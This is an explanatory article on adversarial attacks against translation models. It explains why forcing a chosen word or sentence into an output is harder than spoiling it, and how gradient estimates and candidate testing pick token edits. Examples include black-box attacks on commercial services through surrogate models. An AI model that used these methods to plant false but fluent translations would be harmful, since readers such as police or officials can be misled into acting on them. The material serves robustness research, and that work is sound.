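# Targeted and untargeted attacks on translation systems: why a chosen output is harder to force, and why accurate gradients matter

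## What is a targeted attack on a translation system?

Machine translation is the use of a computer program to translate text from one language into another. Since the mid-2010s, that program has usually been a neural network trained on large collections of human translations. A small change to the network's input, sometimes a single character, can cause a large error in its output. Researchers first studied this weakness in image classifiers. An attack alters an input on purpose to cause an error, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

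A targeted attack on a translation system succeeds only if a word, phrase or sentence that the attacker chose beforehand appears in the translation, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the translation gets worse or merely changes.

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates what an attacker might want with the English sentence "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", which should be translated into German as "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten". If "verhaftet" (arrests) replaces "hilft" (helps), the German sentence means that the policeman is arresting the protesters. No other word has to change, because "Demonstranten" has the same form after either verb, though the clause about keeping order now fits a little oddly. The paper does not report this example as a successful attack.

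The attacker must make the system output "verhaftet" while a human reader still understands the English to be about helping. Changing "helps" to "arrests" will also produce "verhaftet", but this isn't an attack because "verhaftet" is the correct translation of "arrests".

### How a translation model produces a sentence

A translation model takes tokens as input and produces tokens as output. A token can be a character, a piece of a word or a whole word, depending on the design. The models that Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) attacked in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* take characters as input and produce English words from vocabularies of 49,000 to 69,000 entries.

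The model first turns each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In the classic design, an encoder condenses the embeddings into a numerical summary of the sentence. A decoder then produces the translation from left to right, one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's summary and the prefix (the output tokens already produced) to compute a raw score, or logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the output vocabulary.

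The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of word w, its probability is

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. Take the step just after "Polizist", and suppose (these numbers are invented) that "hilft" has a logit of 9, "verhaftet" has 5, and everything else is too low to matter. The gap of 4 makes "hilft" about 55 times as likely, or 98.2% against 1.8%.

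The model adds each token it writes to the prefix, then uses the longer prefix to score candidates for the next token. If it writes "verhaftet", the scores of all the later words change too, and the model may well finish the sentence differently, because arresting protesters is not usually a way to keep their own assembly in order.

A decoder turns the model's probabilities into a translation. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step. Beam search extends several partial translations at each step, keeps the few that score best, and returns the best complete one. The two methods can produce different translations. Suppose the first word could be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a translation with probability 0.18. Beam search with two candidates also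 keeps B and finds a translation with probability 0.36. An attack that works against one decoder can therefore fail against the other.

General-purpose language models now do much of this work. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside entries in the field's main annual competition that year used a language model, often after extra training, and that Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Specialised models still exist, though. In tests that the Tencent Hunyuan Team published in *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's own translation model scored 88.5 out of 100, more than any general model with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol scored 92.1 with reasoning switched on, and Microsoft Translator scored 71.1.

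Most general language models have no separate encoder. They take the instruction and the source sentence as the beginning of a text and continue it token by token. They still compute logits, apply a softmax and condition each token on the prefix, so the terms used in the older attack studies still apply, though the success rates reported there may not.

### Scoring a translation, and scoring an attack

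Log-loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. With the invented numbers above, "hilft" has a log-loss of about 0.02 and "verhaftet" about 4.0.

Scoring a whole sentence this way requires a prefix at every step. The usual solution is teacher forcing, which scores a fixed target text as if the model had written it. To score the third word of "Polizist verhaftet Demonstranten", the program supplies "Polizist verhaftet" as the prefix, even though the model would have written "Polizist hilft" on its own. Developers commonly train translation models this way. An attacker can use the same method, but the resulting score may describe a continuation that the model never produces, because it never generates the prefix.

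The attacker also needs an attack loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. In the running example, this could be the log-loss of "verhaftet", since the word appears once its log-loss is low enough. The gradient is the list of rates at which the attack loss changes as each part of the input changes. These rates exist because embeddings are numbers, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. They are a strong guide to where to look for an edit, but they don't specify one, because no English word lies a hundredth of the way between "helps" and another word.

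BLEU, for decades the standard automatic measure of translation quality, compares a translation with a reference, usually a human one. It calculates what share of the translation's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. It then averages those shares, lowers the score if the translation is too short, and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 100. For a sense of scale, *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) reports scores of 32.0 for Google and 32.9 for Bing on a standard English–German news test.

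Attack studies also use BLEU to compare the translations before and after an attack. If only "hilft" changes to "verhaftet" in the running example, the new German still scores about 78 against the old, which by BLEU alone is a small change. Nine of the ten tokens match (counting the comma), as do seven of the nine two-token sequences, six of the eight three-token sequences and five of the seven four-token sequences.

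### From any change to a chosen sentence

An attacker's least demanding goal is to change the translation in any way. The attack succeeds even if the German output only gains an article at the start, becoming "Der Polizist hilft". Cheng and colleagues did not pursue this goal, which they considered trivial for their method, and noted that the changed words may be as unimportant as "the" and "a".

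They began instead with outputs that share no words with the original translation. The condition they write down is looser. It requires only that the word at each position differ from the original word at that position, so a translation shifted one place to the right could pass with most of its words unchanged.

In a removal attack, the attacker tries to remove one chosen word from the translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this a controlled attack and suggest that it could protect privacy, by making a sensitive name hard to translate, or corrupt the meaning, by deleting a word such as "not" or "joked". In the running example, "hilft" would disappear and the other words would stay.

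Removing a chosen word is a stricter goal than producing a translation with no word in common with the original, because the attacker also wants to keep the rest of the translation. Without that requirement, removal would be the weaker demand, since a translation that shares no words with the original has also lost the chosen word. For Ebrahimi and colleagues, the ideal result is the original translation with a placeholder in one slot and everything else unchanged. They judge a real attack by how close its BLEU score comes to that of the ideal. If the threshold is high enough, an attack that removes the word by garbling the whole sentence fails.

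An attack that forces one chosen word into the translation is a targeted attack proper, but the two groups of researchers define such attacks differently. For Cheng and colleagues, "verhaftet" may appear at any position, and the other words can be anything. For Ebrahimi and colleagues, the new word should replace a particular old one while the rest of the translation stays the same, so an attack that succeeds under the first definition can fail under the second.

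Even the second definition allows other parts of the translation to change. In one published example, the attack turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in an English translation from German. The sentence introduces a man who makes violins and practises psychotherapy. The translation was already poor before the attack, calling him a "wizard maker", and the attack changed that to "brick maker" as well. These results come from small 2018 research models.

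An attacker can also ask for several words at once. Cheng and colleagues count such an attack as a success only if every word on the list appears, so each added word makes the attack harder. For example, if the English mentions no journalists, getting both "verhaftet" and "Journalisten" into the German is harder than getting "verhaftet" alone.

The strictest goal is to make the model output a chosen sentence, word for word. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work that made a model decode nonsense into arbitrary sentences, so this goal is achievable, at least when the attacker doesn't care whether the input means anything. That is a large concession, because the altered English in the running example has to pass for a sentence about a helpful policeman.

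Some goals do not fit on this scale, because an attacker may want a certain kind of failure without having a particular output word in mind. Wallace and colleagues also looked for phrases that make a system drop the text that follows them, and they mention attacks by others that produce absurdly long translations.

### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. It showed him leaning against a bulldozer at Beitar Ilit, the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log in *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. No Arabic-speaking officer read his post before the arrest.

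A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistake, as Magid reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (2017). But according to Arab News, in *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had arrested a man by mistake on suspicion of incitement and then released him. They would neither confirm nor deny the further details in Haaretz.

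This mistake was an accident, not an attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute it to confusion between two Arabic words that differ by one character, but that explanation may be too neat, since Language Log found the published description of the mistake puzzling.

The case matters to the study of attacks because the wrong output was believable. Ebrahimi and colleagues compare "attack them" with another possible mistranslation of "good morning", "fish bicycle". The two are equally wrong as translations, but an officer who reads "fish bicycle" under a photograph will presumably conclude that the software has broken down, and perhaps ask someone who knows Arabic. "Attack them" is fluent and looks like something a person might write, so the reader has no reason to doubt it.

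In a similar accident in 2019, Google's system translated "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China, and the company drew criticism for it. Wallace and colleagues, who describe both accidents, note that the public finds such errors only occasionally and by chance, whereas an attacker could search for them systematically.

### What the attacker can see

How well such a search works depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit text and read the translations.

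Criminals usually can't get white-box access to a commercial service, but a model's developers always have it, and anyone can have it for a model whose parameters are public. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that white-box tests approximate the worst case for a given model and input, and so can expose weaknesses that a blind search would miss. The black-box attacker in their experiments is nearly blind, since it makes random edits.

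Wallace and colleagues attacked black-box systems from Google, Bing and Systran, which gave them only finished translations, without probabilities or logits. In the running example, an attacker with this access sees "hilft" after every failed edit and cannot tell how close the system came to choosing "verhaftet". Wallace and colleagues therefore trained their own models, called surrogates, to imitate the services. They attacked the surrogates using gradients, then tried the resulting inputs on the services themselves.

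Their attacks date from April 2020, and the services have changed since. In December 2025, Google began using its Gemini models for text in Google Translate, starting in the United States and India with English and nearly 20 other languages (Yao, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, 2025).

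## Why is forcing a chosen word harder than spoiling a translation?

An attacker who wants "verhaftet" in the German translation needs a different attack loss from one who only wants a bad translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues build all their attack losses from the log-loss J(x, y), where x is the source text and y is a translation. Let t be a word in the current translation and t′ the word the attacker wants in its place.

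- An untargeted attack raises J(x, y), the log-loss of the whole translation.
- A removal attack raises J(x, y_t), the log-loss of the word t alone.
- A targeted attack lowers J(x, y_t′), the log-loss of the word t′.

The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so whatever "hilft" loses must go to other words. An untargeted or removal attacker doesn't care which words gain it, but a targeted attacker needs it to go to the chosen word. Lowering the probability of "hilft" doesn't help a targeted attacker if everything it loses goes to a different word, such as "unterstützt" (supports).

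The removal and targeted losses also do not penalize damage to the rest of the sentence. J(x, y_t′) can fall even when every other word becomes nonsense, and Ebrahimi and colleagues detect this only afterwards, by comparing the finished translation with the ideal one.

### Losses that compare a word with its strongest rival

Cheng and colleagues use logits instead. Under greedy decoding a word appears if its logit is the highest at its position, so their losses measure how far a word is from the top. Write g_i(w) for the gap at position i between a word w and its strongest rival:

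g_i(w) = (highest logit of any other word at i) − (logit of w at i).

The gap is positive if w is behind and negative if w leads. If s_i is the original word at position i, the loss for an attack that aims at no overlap is

L = Σ max(−ε, −g_i(s_i)),

where the sum runs over all positions. Each term is positive while the original word leads, and it falls as a rival catches up. The number ε is a safety margin. Once the original word trails by ε, its term stays at −ε and no longer affects the gradient, which leaves the search free to work on positions where the original word still leads.

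For a single keyword k, the loss is

L = min max(−ε, g_i(k)),

where the minimum runs over all positions. It picks out the one place where the keyword is closest to winning and ignores the rest of the sentence. With several keywords, the loss is the sum of one such minimum for each.

Log-loss has no cut-off like this. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the example of a speech recogniser that outputs "ABCX" when the attacker wants "ABCD". Log-loss still falls when the attacker makes the "A" more certain, although only the last letter has to change. The noise they added to recordings was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original sound with a log-loss, and 38 decibels quieter with a loss that ignores letters that already match the target. However, the quieter noise worked reliably only against greedy decoding.

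Two keywords can compete for the same position. Suppose an attacker wants both "dog" and "cat", and each is close to having the highest score at the second position. Both minimums are then small and the loss is low, even though the sentence can't start with both "A dog" and "A cat". Cheng and colleagues therefore add a mask that sets the gap to infinity at any position where one of the keywords already has the highest score, so the attack has to place the other keyword elsewhere.

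As printed, the mask in Seq2Sick blocks a position even for the keyword already predicted there, which can't be the intent. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same loss against image-captioning programs, but its mask blocks the position only for the other keywords. Four of its five authors also worked on Seq2Sick, so the difference is probably a notation error.

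### A gap of 0.4 and a gap of 7

Suppose a model translating a greeting into English is about to choose the first word. The logits below are invented, and all other words score too low to matter.

| Word | Logit | Probability | Distance behind "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 5.0 | 54.8% | – |
| fine | 4.6 | 36.7% | 0.4 |
| warm | 3.0 | 7.4% | 2.0 |
| cold | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| attack | −2.0 | 0.05% | 7.0 |

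To cause any error, the attacker needs a shift of just over 0.4 between "good" and "fine". "Good" can fall, "fine" can rise, or each can move half the way. Removing "good" from this position takes the same shift.

Forcing "attack" requires raising its logit by just over 7.0 relative to that of "good". Lowering "good" alone isn't enough. If an edit cuts the logit of "good" by 7.5 and leaves the others unchanged, the model outputs "fine", and the logit of "attack" is still 6.6 lower. The edit must favour "attack" in particular, because its logit has to exceed those of "fine", "warm" and "cold" as well.

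A gap of 7.0 means that more edits are useless than with a gap of 0.4. Many small changes to the input could move "good" out of first place, but few of them would lift "attack" past four other words. The larger gap doesn't mean 17.5 times as much work, though, because changing one input word shifts all the logits at once, by different amounts, and the right word might close the whole gap in a single step.

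### Counting the outputs that would do

Counting the possible wrong translations shows the same imbalance. If a translation has 20 positions and the vocabulary has 30,000 words, changing exactly one word gives 20 × 29,999, or about 600,000, different wrong translations. An untargeted attacker can use any of them. An attacker who needs one particular new word anywhere in the translation can use only 20, and one who needs that word in a particular position can use only 1.

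Cheng and colleagues extend this argument to whole sentences. They write that if every possible output sentence is a label, a targeted attack has to hit one label among an almost infinite number, and the target takes up nearly none of the search space. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) also treats translation as classification with infinitely many labels. However, its attacks only had to spoil the output, and having many labels doesn't protect against that. They cut BLEU by up to 64% of its original value on the services of Baidu, Ali and Google.

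But a large number of possible errors doesn't make each one probable. Most of the 600,000 are nonsense that the model would hardly ever write, with a word like "carburettor" where "good" should be, and many are probably harder to force than "attack". The untargeted attacker benefits because "fine" is only 0.4 away, and would benefit just as much if the vocabulary had 500 words.

Ebrahimi and colleagues have evidence for this. They expected to fail for most words in the vocabulary, so they chose as the new word the one that the model ranked second at that point, or one further down the list. The success rate for the 100th most likely word was less than a tenth of the rate for the second most likely, even though both goals require one word in one place and so are identical by the count.

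That drop is not universal. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on newer English–French and English–German models, but let their program choose the position where the new word was closest to being selected. For French, the attack succeeded in 76.1% of sentences with the 2nd likeliest word, 80.8% with the 10th and 85.5% with the 100th. They don't explain the rise. However, the similarity between the altered and the original English fell from 0.91 to 0.84 as the target words became less likely (1 would mean no difference in meaning). Their program also loosens the similarity requirement and tries again whenever it fails, which may be why it succeeded with the harder targets.

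Likelihood matters for whole sentences too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, translated each target sentence back and forth between languages with the victim model and noted which wording came out most often. For example, "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?". Aiming for that wording brought the model's output closer in meaning to the target.

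Some outputs are impossible. A model usually computes its logits from an internal list of numbers much shorter than the vocabulary, so there can be words that no input would make score highest. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such words in 150 public language and translation models and found them in 13. The words are very rare, so this is no real defence, but a count of outcomes would still include them.

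### What Seq2Sick achieved

The Seq2Sick experiments are useful because they pursue several goals with one method against one model. Cheng and colleagues trained an English–German translator on 453,000 sentence pairs, using an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They attacked it on 500 short sentences, averaging 11.5 words, with a search that uses gradients to decide which words to replace. The keywords were randomly chosen German nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

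They also attacked a similar network that shortens news sentences into headlines. The summarisation figures below cover three collections of 500 to 1,000 inputs each, and the inputs average 30 to 36 words.

| Goal | Translation: success | Words changed | Summarisation: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 89.4% | 3.5 | 84.2–86.0% | 2.2–2.9 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 |
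| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 | 87.6–96.5% | 5.0–5.6 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 | 37.4–43.0% | 8.9–9.4 |

Each extra keyword lowered the success rate and raised the number of changed words. To force three keywords into a translation, the attack replaced 5.3 of the 11.5 words in the sentence, nearly half, and still failed about three times in ten. The BLEU score between the altered English and the original was 20.5, compared with 70.5 for one keyword. Forcing three keywords was harder still in summarisation, perhaps because a headline of seven or eight words has little room for them.

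Cheng and colleagues call the keyword attack more challenging than the no-overlap attack, but their results seem to show the opposite. The keyword attack succeeded every time with a single keyword, while the no-overlap attack succeeded only 89.4% of the time. This is even more surprising because far more outputs satisfy the no-overlap goal. If 20 words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,000, the output would differ from the original at every position 99.9% of the time, but would contain a given keyword only about once in 1,500 tries.

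They don't come out at random, of course. After a small edit, the model goes on translating the words that the attacker left alone, and most of the old translation stays where it was. A no-overlap attack has to dislodge all of it, which is why its loss is a sum over positions. A keyword has to win only one position, any position, and the rest of the sentence can stay the same or fall apart. So a single keyword actually fixes very little of the output. (Some of the keyword successes may also have been cheap, because the edit put the keyword's English equivalent into the source.)

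The no-overlap attack would have looked even harder if Cheng and colleagues had checked for shared words anywhere in the two translations, instead of comparing them position by position. One of their published successes changes "Ein Kind im Wasser" to a sentence that still contains "Wasser", one position later.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that their success rate dropped sharply when they fixed the keyword's position in advance instead of letting the program look for the best position at every step.

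Removing a word leaves even more freedom than placing a keyword anywhere, since any other word can replace it. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two goals on one English–Chinese model with 1,418 test sentences. The paper's gradient-guided word-substitution attack removed a chosen word in 84.64% of cases but forced a chosen new word into the translation in only 0.85%. Replacing 30% of the input tokens at random removed the word in 53.89% of cases and never forced one. Seq2Sick, which searches specifically for edits that produce the keyword, forced one in 59.17%. Some of these successes are not real, because the edits deleted or inserted the English for the chosen word, but the contrast is far too large for that to explain.

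### When fixing more words helps

An attack, then, gets harder as the attacker fixes more of the output, though the clearest evidence against this rule comes from image captioning. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) added faint noise to photographs to make a program write a chosen caption, with each chosen word in its exact place. The attack succeeded in 99.3% of cases when they chose the full caption, 91.5% when they left one word free, 75.9% with two free words and 56.0% with three.

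Leaving three words open can't make the goal harder for a perfect attacker, because any noise that produces the full caption also meets the looser goal. The difficulty comes from the search. The words after a gap depend on what the model writes in the gap, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. A full caption has no gaps, and it was also a sentence the same model had written for another photograph, so each word made the next one likely. With a second search method, success fell much less, from 98.1% for full captions to 75.3% with three words left open, which also suggests that the difficulty comes from the search.

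When Xu and colleagues fixed only one, two or three words and left the rest open, the success rate showed no trend (89.1%, 86.2% and 89.2%), but the amount of noise rose from 3.03 to 3.56 and 3.66 on their measure.

Studies of speech recognition disagree on whether longer targets are harder to force. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target phrase required about 0.1 decibels more noise. *FAAG* (2022), which tests a faster way of making adversarial recordings, reports that phrase length determined neither the success rate nor the distortion.

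Specifying more of the output never makes the goal less demanding, but it can make a successful input easier to find if the extra words form a sentence that the model is likely to produce. Random keywords, like those in Seq2Sick, don't make the search easier in this way.

### Newer models, newer attacks

Cheng and colleagues also tried their one-keyword attack on a transformer, a network in which every token can draw directly on every other token. Most translation models today are transformers. The success rate was 17% lower, so presumably about 83%, which they took as a sign that transformers are more robust.

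Wu and colleagues found something similar for removal. They compared an LSTM and a transformer under stricter rules that let the attacker change only the other words in the sentence. Four of the five attacks did worse on the transformer, by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the fifth did very slightly better. Their own attack, the strongest of the five, dropped from 82.8% to 72.9%.

However, some of the apparent robustness comes from using an old attack. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran Seq2Sick on transformers with the keyword "war", it succeeded in 86.7% of sentences for French but only 27.4% for German. Their own method raised the success rate to 99.3% for French and 83.8% for German.

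### Are sequence models more robust than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models which turn one sequence into another are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers. They give two reasons. The first is that text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and a reader can see that a word is different. The second is that these models have an almost infinite number of possible outputs, whereas a classifier picks one of perhaps 10 or 1,000 labels.

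Seq2Sick includes no attack of its own on an image classifier, and there is no obvious way to compare changing five words with adding faint noise to a photograph. A bigger problem is that text translation has both a discrete input and a huge output space, so Seq2Sick can't show which of them makes the attack hard. Systems that turn pictures or sound into sentences can help here, because they keep the huge output space but give the attacker a continuous input.

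The captioning attack by Chen and colleagues is the closest comparison, since it uses almost the same keyword loss as Seq2Sick. It forced one, two and three keywords in 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% of cases. It also forced exact full captions in 95.8% of cases, with noise that people can't see. In translation, the success rate fell from 100% for one keyword to 69.6% for three. If the size of the output space were the main obstacle, the captioning success rates should be much lower.

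Targeted attacks also succeed on speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner paired 100 recordings with 10 wrong transcriptions each, and forced every one exactly. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) also reports 100% success on arbitrary full sentences, with noise that was effectively inaudible in a test with human listeners. But the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked scores the letters for each slice of sound without using the text it has already produced. A translation system does use its earlier output, so one might still suspect that this protects it.

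Liu and colleagues removed most of that doubt in 2025 by attacking speech translators, which produce their output token by token, as text translators do. They tried to force short insults such as "Shame on you" into the English output of a model called Seamless Large. They succeeded in 59 of 60 cases with the largest noise limit, 52 with one fifth of that limit, and 32 with one fiftieth of it.

The test was lenient in counting a paraphrase of the insult as a success, and listeners rated the recordings lower as the noise increased. Even so, the attack succeeded most of the time against a translation system with an enormous output space, once the attacker could make small continuous changes to the input.

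The claim therefore holds up better for text input than for sequence output. Producing sentences adds some difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that when images fooled the image-recognition part of the captioning system every time, the false object, or a broader term for it, reached the caption in only 22.4% or 34.5% of cases, depending on the method. But their own attack on the whole system did far better with less noise, so the low figures mostly show that the attacker's loss must cover the whole system.

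Cheng and colleagues also point out that there are some sentences a model cannot produce. This is also true of captioning models. In a small test by Xu and colleagues, only one of three could be pushed into the passive voice, and none produced a relative clause.

Targeted attacks are still harder than untargeted ones when the input is continuous, such as an image, at least for an attacker without access to the victim model's gradients. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two existing image attacks on four open models that answer in text. On average, the attacks succeeded in 14.1% and 15.4% of cases when the attacker wanted a particular meaning in the answer, and in 42.6% and 45.0% when any wrong answer would do.

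## How do gradients show the attacker which words to change?

An attacker who adds noise to a photograph can follow the gradient directly. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the attack loss, and the changes add up until the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. This works because the gradient is accurate for small steps and any list of pixel values is still a picture.

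Text doesn't allow such small steps. The attacker has to replace "helps" with another word, whose embedding may be far away, and the gradient at "helps" only describes how the loss changes close to that word's embedding.

Trying every edit is too slow. A sentence of 12 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 allows about 360,000 replacements of a single token, and the attacker has to run the model once for each. Replacing two tokens at once allows about 59 billion combinations. Attackers can search a small part of this space without gradients, but such attacks used to be less effective than attacks on images, as Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) note in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. A leading earlier attack cut the accuracy of one news classifier from 94.2% to 10.6%, whereas attacks on image classifiers regularly cut accuracy to zero.

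Researchers have used gradients to choose replacement words in three ways. They estimate the effect of replacing a whole word, adjust the word embeddings in small steps and then map them back to real words, or optimise a probability for every possible replacement.

### Estimating what a replacement would do

Ebrahimi and colleagues attack character-level models, which represent each character of the input as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet. If the alphabet were a, b and c, "a" would be (1, 0, 0) and "b" would be (0, 1, 0).

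Real text is encoded with only zeros and ones, but the model's formulas work with any numbers. The gradient therefore has an entry for every possible character at every position, including characters the text doesn't have there. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that character's number increased slightly.

Replacing "a" with "b" lowers the number for "a" from 1 to 0 and raises the number for "b" from 0 to 1. Write v for this change, a vector with −1 for "a", +1 for "b" and 0 everywhere else. For a very small change, the loss moves by the gradient multiplied by the change, entry by entry, and summed. If the same rule held for the whole replacement, the result would be

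J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J(x) · v = (gradient entry of "b") − (gradient entry of "a").

The estimated effect on the loss of flipping one character to another is the gradient's entry for the new character minus its entry for the old one. This is a first-order estimate, because it uses only the slope of the loss and ignores how the slope changes.

Suppose the entries at one position are 0.3 for "a", 1.1 for "b" and −0.4 for "c", and the text has an "a" there. Changing it to "b" should add 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 to the loss. Changing it to "c" should subtract 0.7, since −0.4 − 0.3 = −0.7. If J is the log-loss of the current translation, an untargeted attacker picks "b". If J is the log-loss of a word that the attacker wants to force, "c" is the better choice. (In practice these two losses have different gradients, so the attacker would have to compute the entries separately for each.)

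This method is attractive because it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model to estimate the effect of every possible character substitution at every position. Ebrahimi and colleagues also write insertions, deletions and swaps as vectors. Deleting a letter moves all the later letters of the word, so its vector combines several substitutions. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried correcting for the different sizes of these vectors and found that it made little difference.

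The same estimate works for models that read whole words or pieces of words. Wallace and colleagues write it as

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where e is the embedding of the old token, e′ is the embedding of the new one, and ∇L is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to e. This is the same calculation in another form, because a model in effect gets an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by a table of embeddings.

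### How good are the estimates?

Ebrahimi and colleagues checked the estimates on a German–English test set of about 1,100 sentences. They changed one character in every word, each time choosing the flip with the highest estimate. For each sentence, they then compared the sum of the estimates with the real rise in log-loss. The Spearman correlation was 0.61. (This measure compares two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other.)

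That result is only indirect evidence that the estimates help an attacker choose between edits. Sentences with a higher predicted rise tended to have a higher real one, but an attacker has to compare different edits to the same sentence. Long sentences also have more words to change, so their predicted and real totals are probably both large, which would produce some correlation even if the estimates were poor. However, changing every word at once is a harsh test, since each estimate assumes that the other words stay the same.

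The estimates also varied less from sentence to sentence than the real effects did. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to linearisation, which approximates the curved loss with a straight line from the current text.

The invented logits from the running example show how large the error can be. "Hilft" leads "verhaftet" by 4 and has a log-loss of about 0.02. If an edit reverses this, so that "verhaftet" leads by 4, the log-loss of "hilft" rises by 4.0. But the curve is almost flat at the start, where each unit of change in the gap between the logits adds only 0.018. Extending that initial slope over the full 8-unit change gives a predicted rise of 0.14, which is about 28 times too small. This calculation also assumes that the estimate gets the change in the logits right.

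An estimate can be far too small and still be useful, because the attacker mainly needs to know which edits to try first. If every estimate were a tenth of the real effect, the estimates would still rank the edits in the right order.

The ranking did help in the removal attacks by Ebrahimi and colleagues. When an attack succeeded in removing the chosen word, the search with gradients changed 1.5 to 1.9 characters on average, depending on the language, compared with 5.3 to 7.7 for random edits. The gradient search also sent the model a fifth to a quarter as many queries. It wasn't much faster overall, because it had to run backward passes and sort the results.

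### Testing the best candidates

One edit is often not enough, and every edit makes the old estimates out of date, so a greedy search makes the best edit, computes a new gradient and repeats. Ebrahimi and colleagues considered targeted attacks the hardest and used a beam search for them, keeping five partly edited texts at a time. They ranked the possible next edits by the real loss so far plus the estimate for the new edit. An earlier version of the method added up the estimates for all the edits and performed worse, presumably because the errors added up too.

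Wallace and colleagues use the estimate only to shortlist candidates, even for a single edit. At each position they take the 50 tokens with the best estimates, put each one into the sentence, run the model and keep the token with the lowest actual loss. For a sentence of 12 tokens, this takes 600 runs instead of 360,000. They report that testing at least 10 or so candidates is critical for strong results.

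Suppose the estimated reductions in loss for the top two word changes are 0.8 and 0.6, but the actual reductions are 0.1 and 1.4. An attacker who relies on the estimates will choose the first change, which barely helps. Testing both would show that the second is better.

This combination of a quick ranking and a slow test is still in use. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) use it in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* to write harder test sentences for translation systems. Their program keeps about 50 versions of a text at a time. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist 200 replacements, draws 64 candidates for each version from the shortlist, and scores all of the roughly 3,200 candidates with the real objective. It also keeps 15 random candidates so that the search doesn't settle too early on similar texts.

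The new texts lowered the average score on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.93 to 0.82. Even Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.11 lower. However, the new texts don't have to keep the original meaning, and one about the Iraq Study Group's report became a text about an old man who insults someone at the market. Human raters gave the new English 2.4 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.0 for the original.

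The gradient in this method comes not from the translation model but from a separate model that predicts how well a text will translate, using only the English. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but it couldn't help force the word "verhaftet" into the translation, because the predictor doesn't produce any German.

### Where the estimates break down

The gradient gives a straight-line estimate of a replacement's effect, and this estimate becomes less reliable as the new word's embedding gets further from the original's. Many replacements are far away, because unrelated words can have very different embeddings. Researchers working on language models have tried two opposite remedies.

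The first is to stay close to the current token. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) looks for glitch tokens, which make a language model behave erratically, for example by failing to repeat them when asked. It uses the estimate only for the 32 tokens nearest to the current one. It generally found fewer glitch tokens when it was allowed more neighbours, and far fewer when there was no limit. But a translation attacker who stays close may miss the replacement that works, which could be anywhere in the vocabulary.

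In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) compute the gradient several times, with different random tokens in the position they want to change. They average these estimates and test the best candidates with the real objective. Averaging worked better than a single estimate made at the current token. They suspect that the average is less noisy and describes the loss better across the whole vocabulary.

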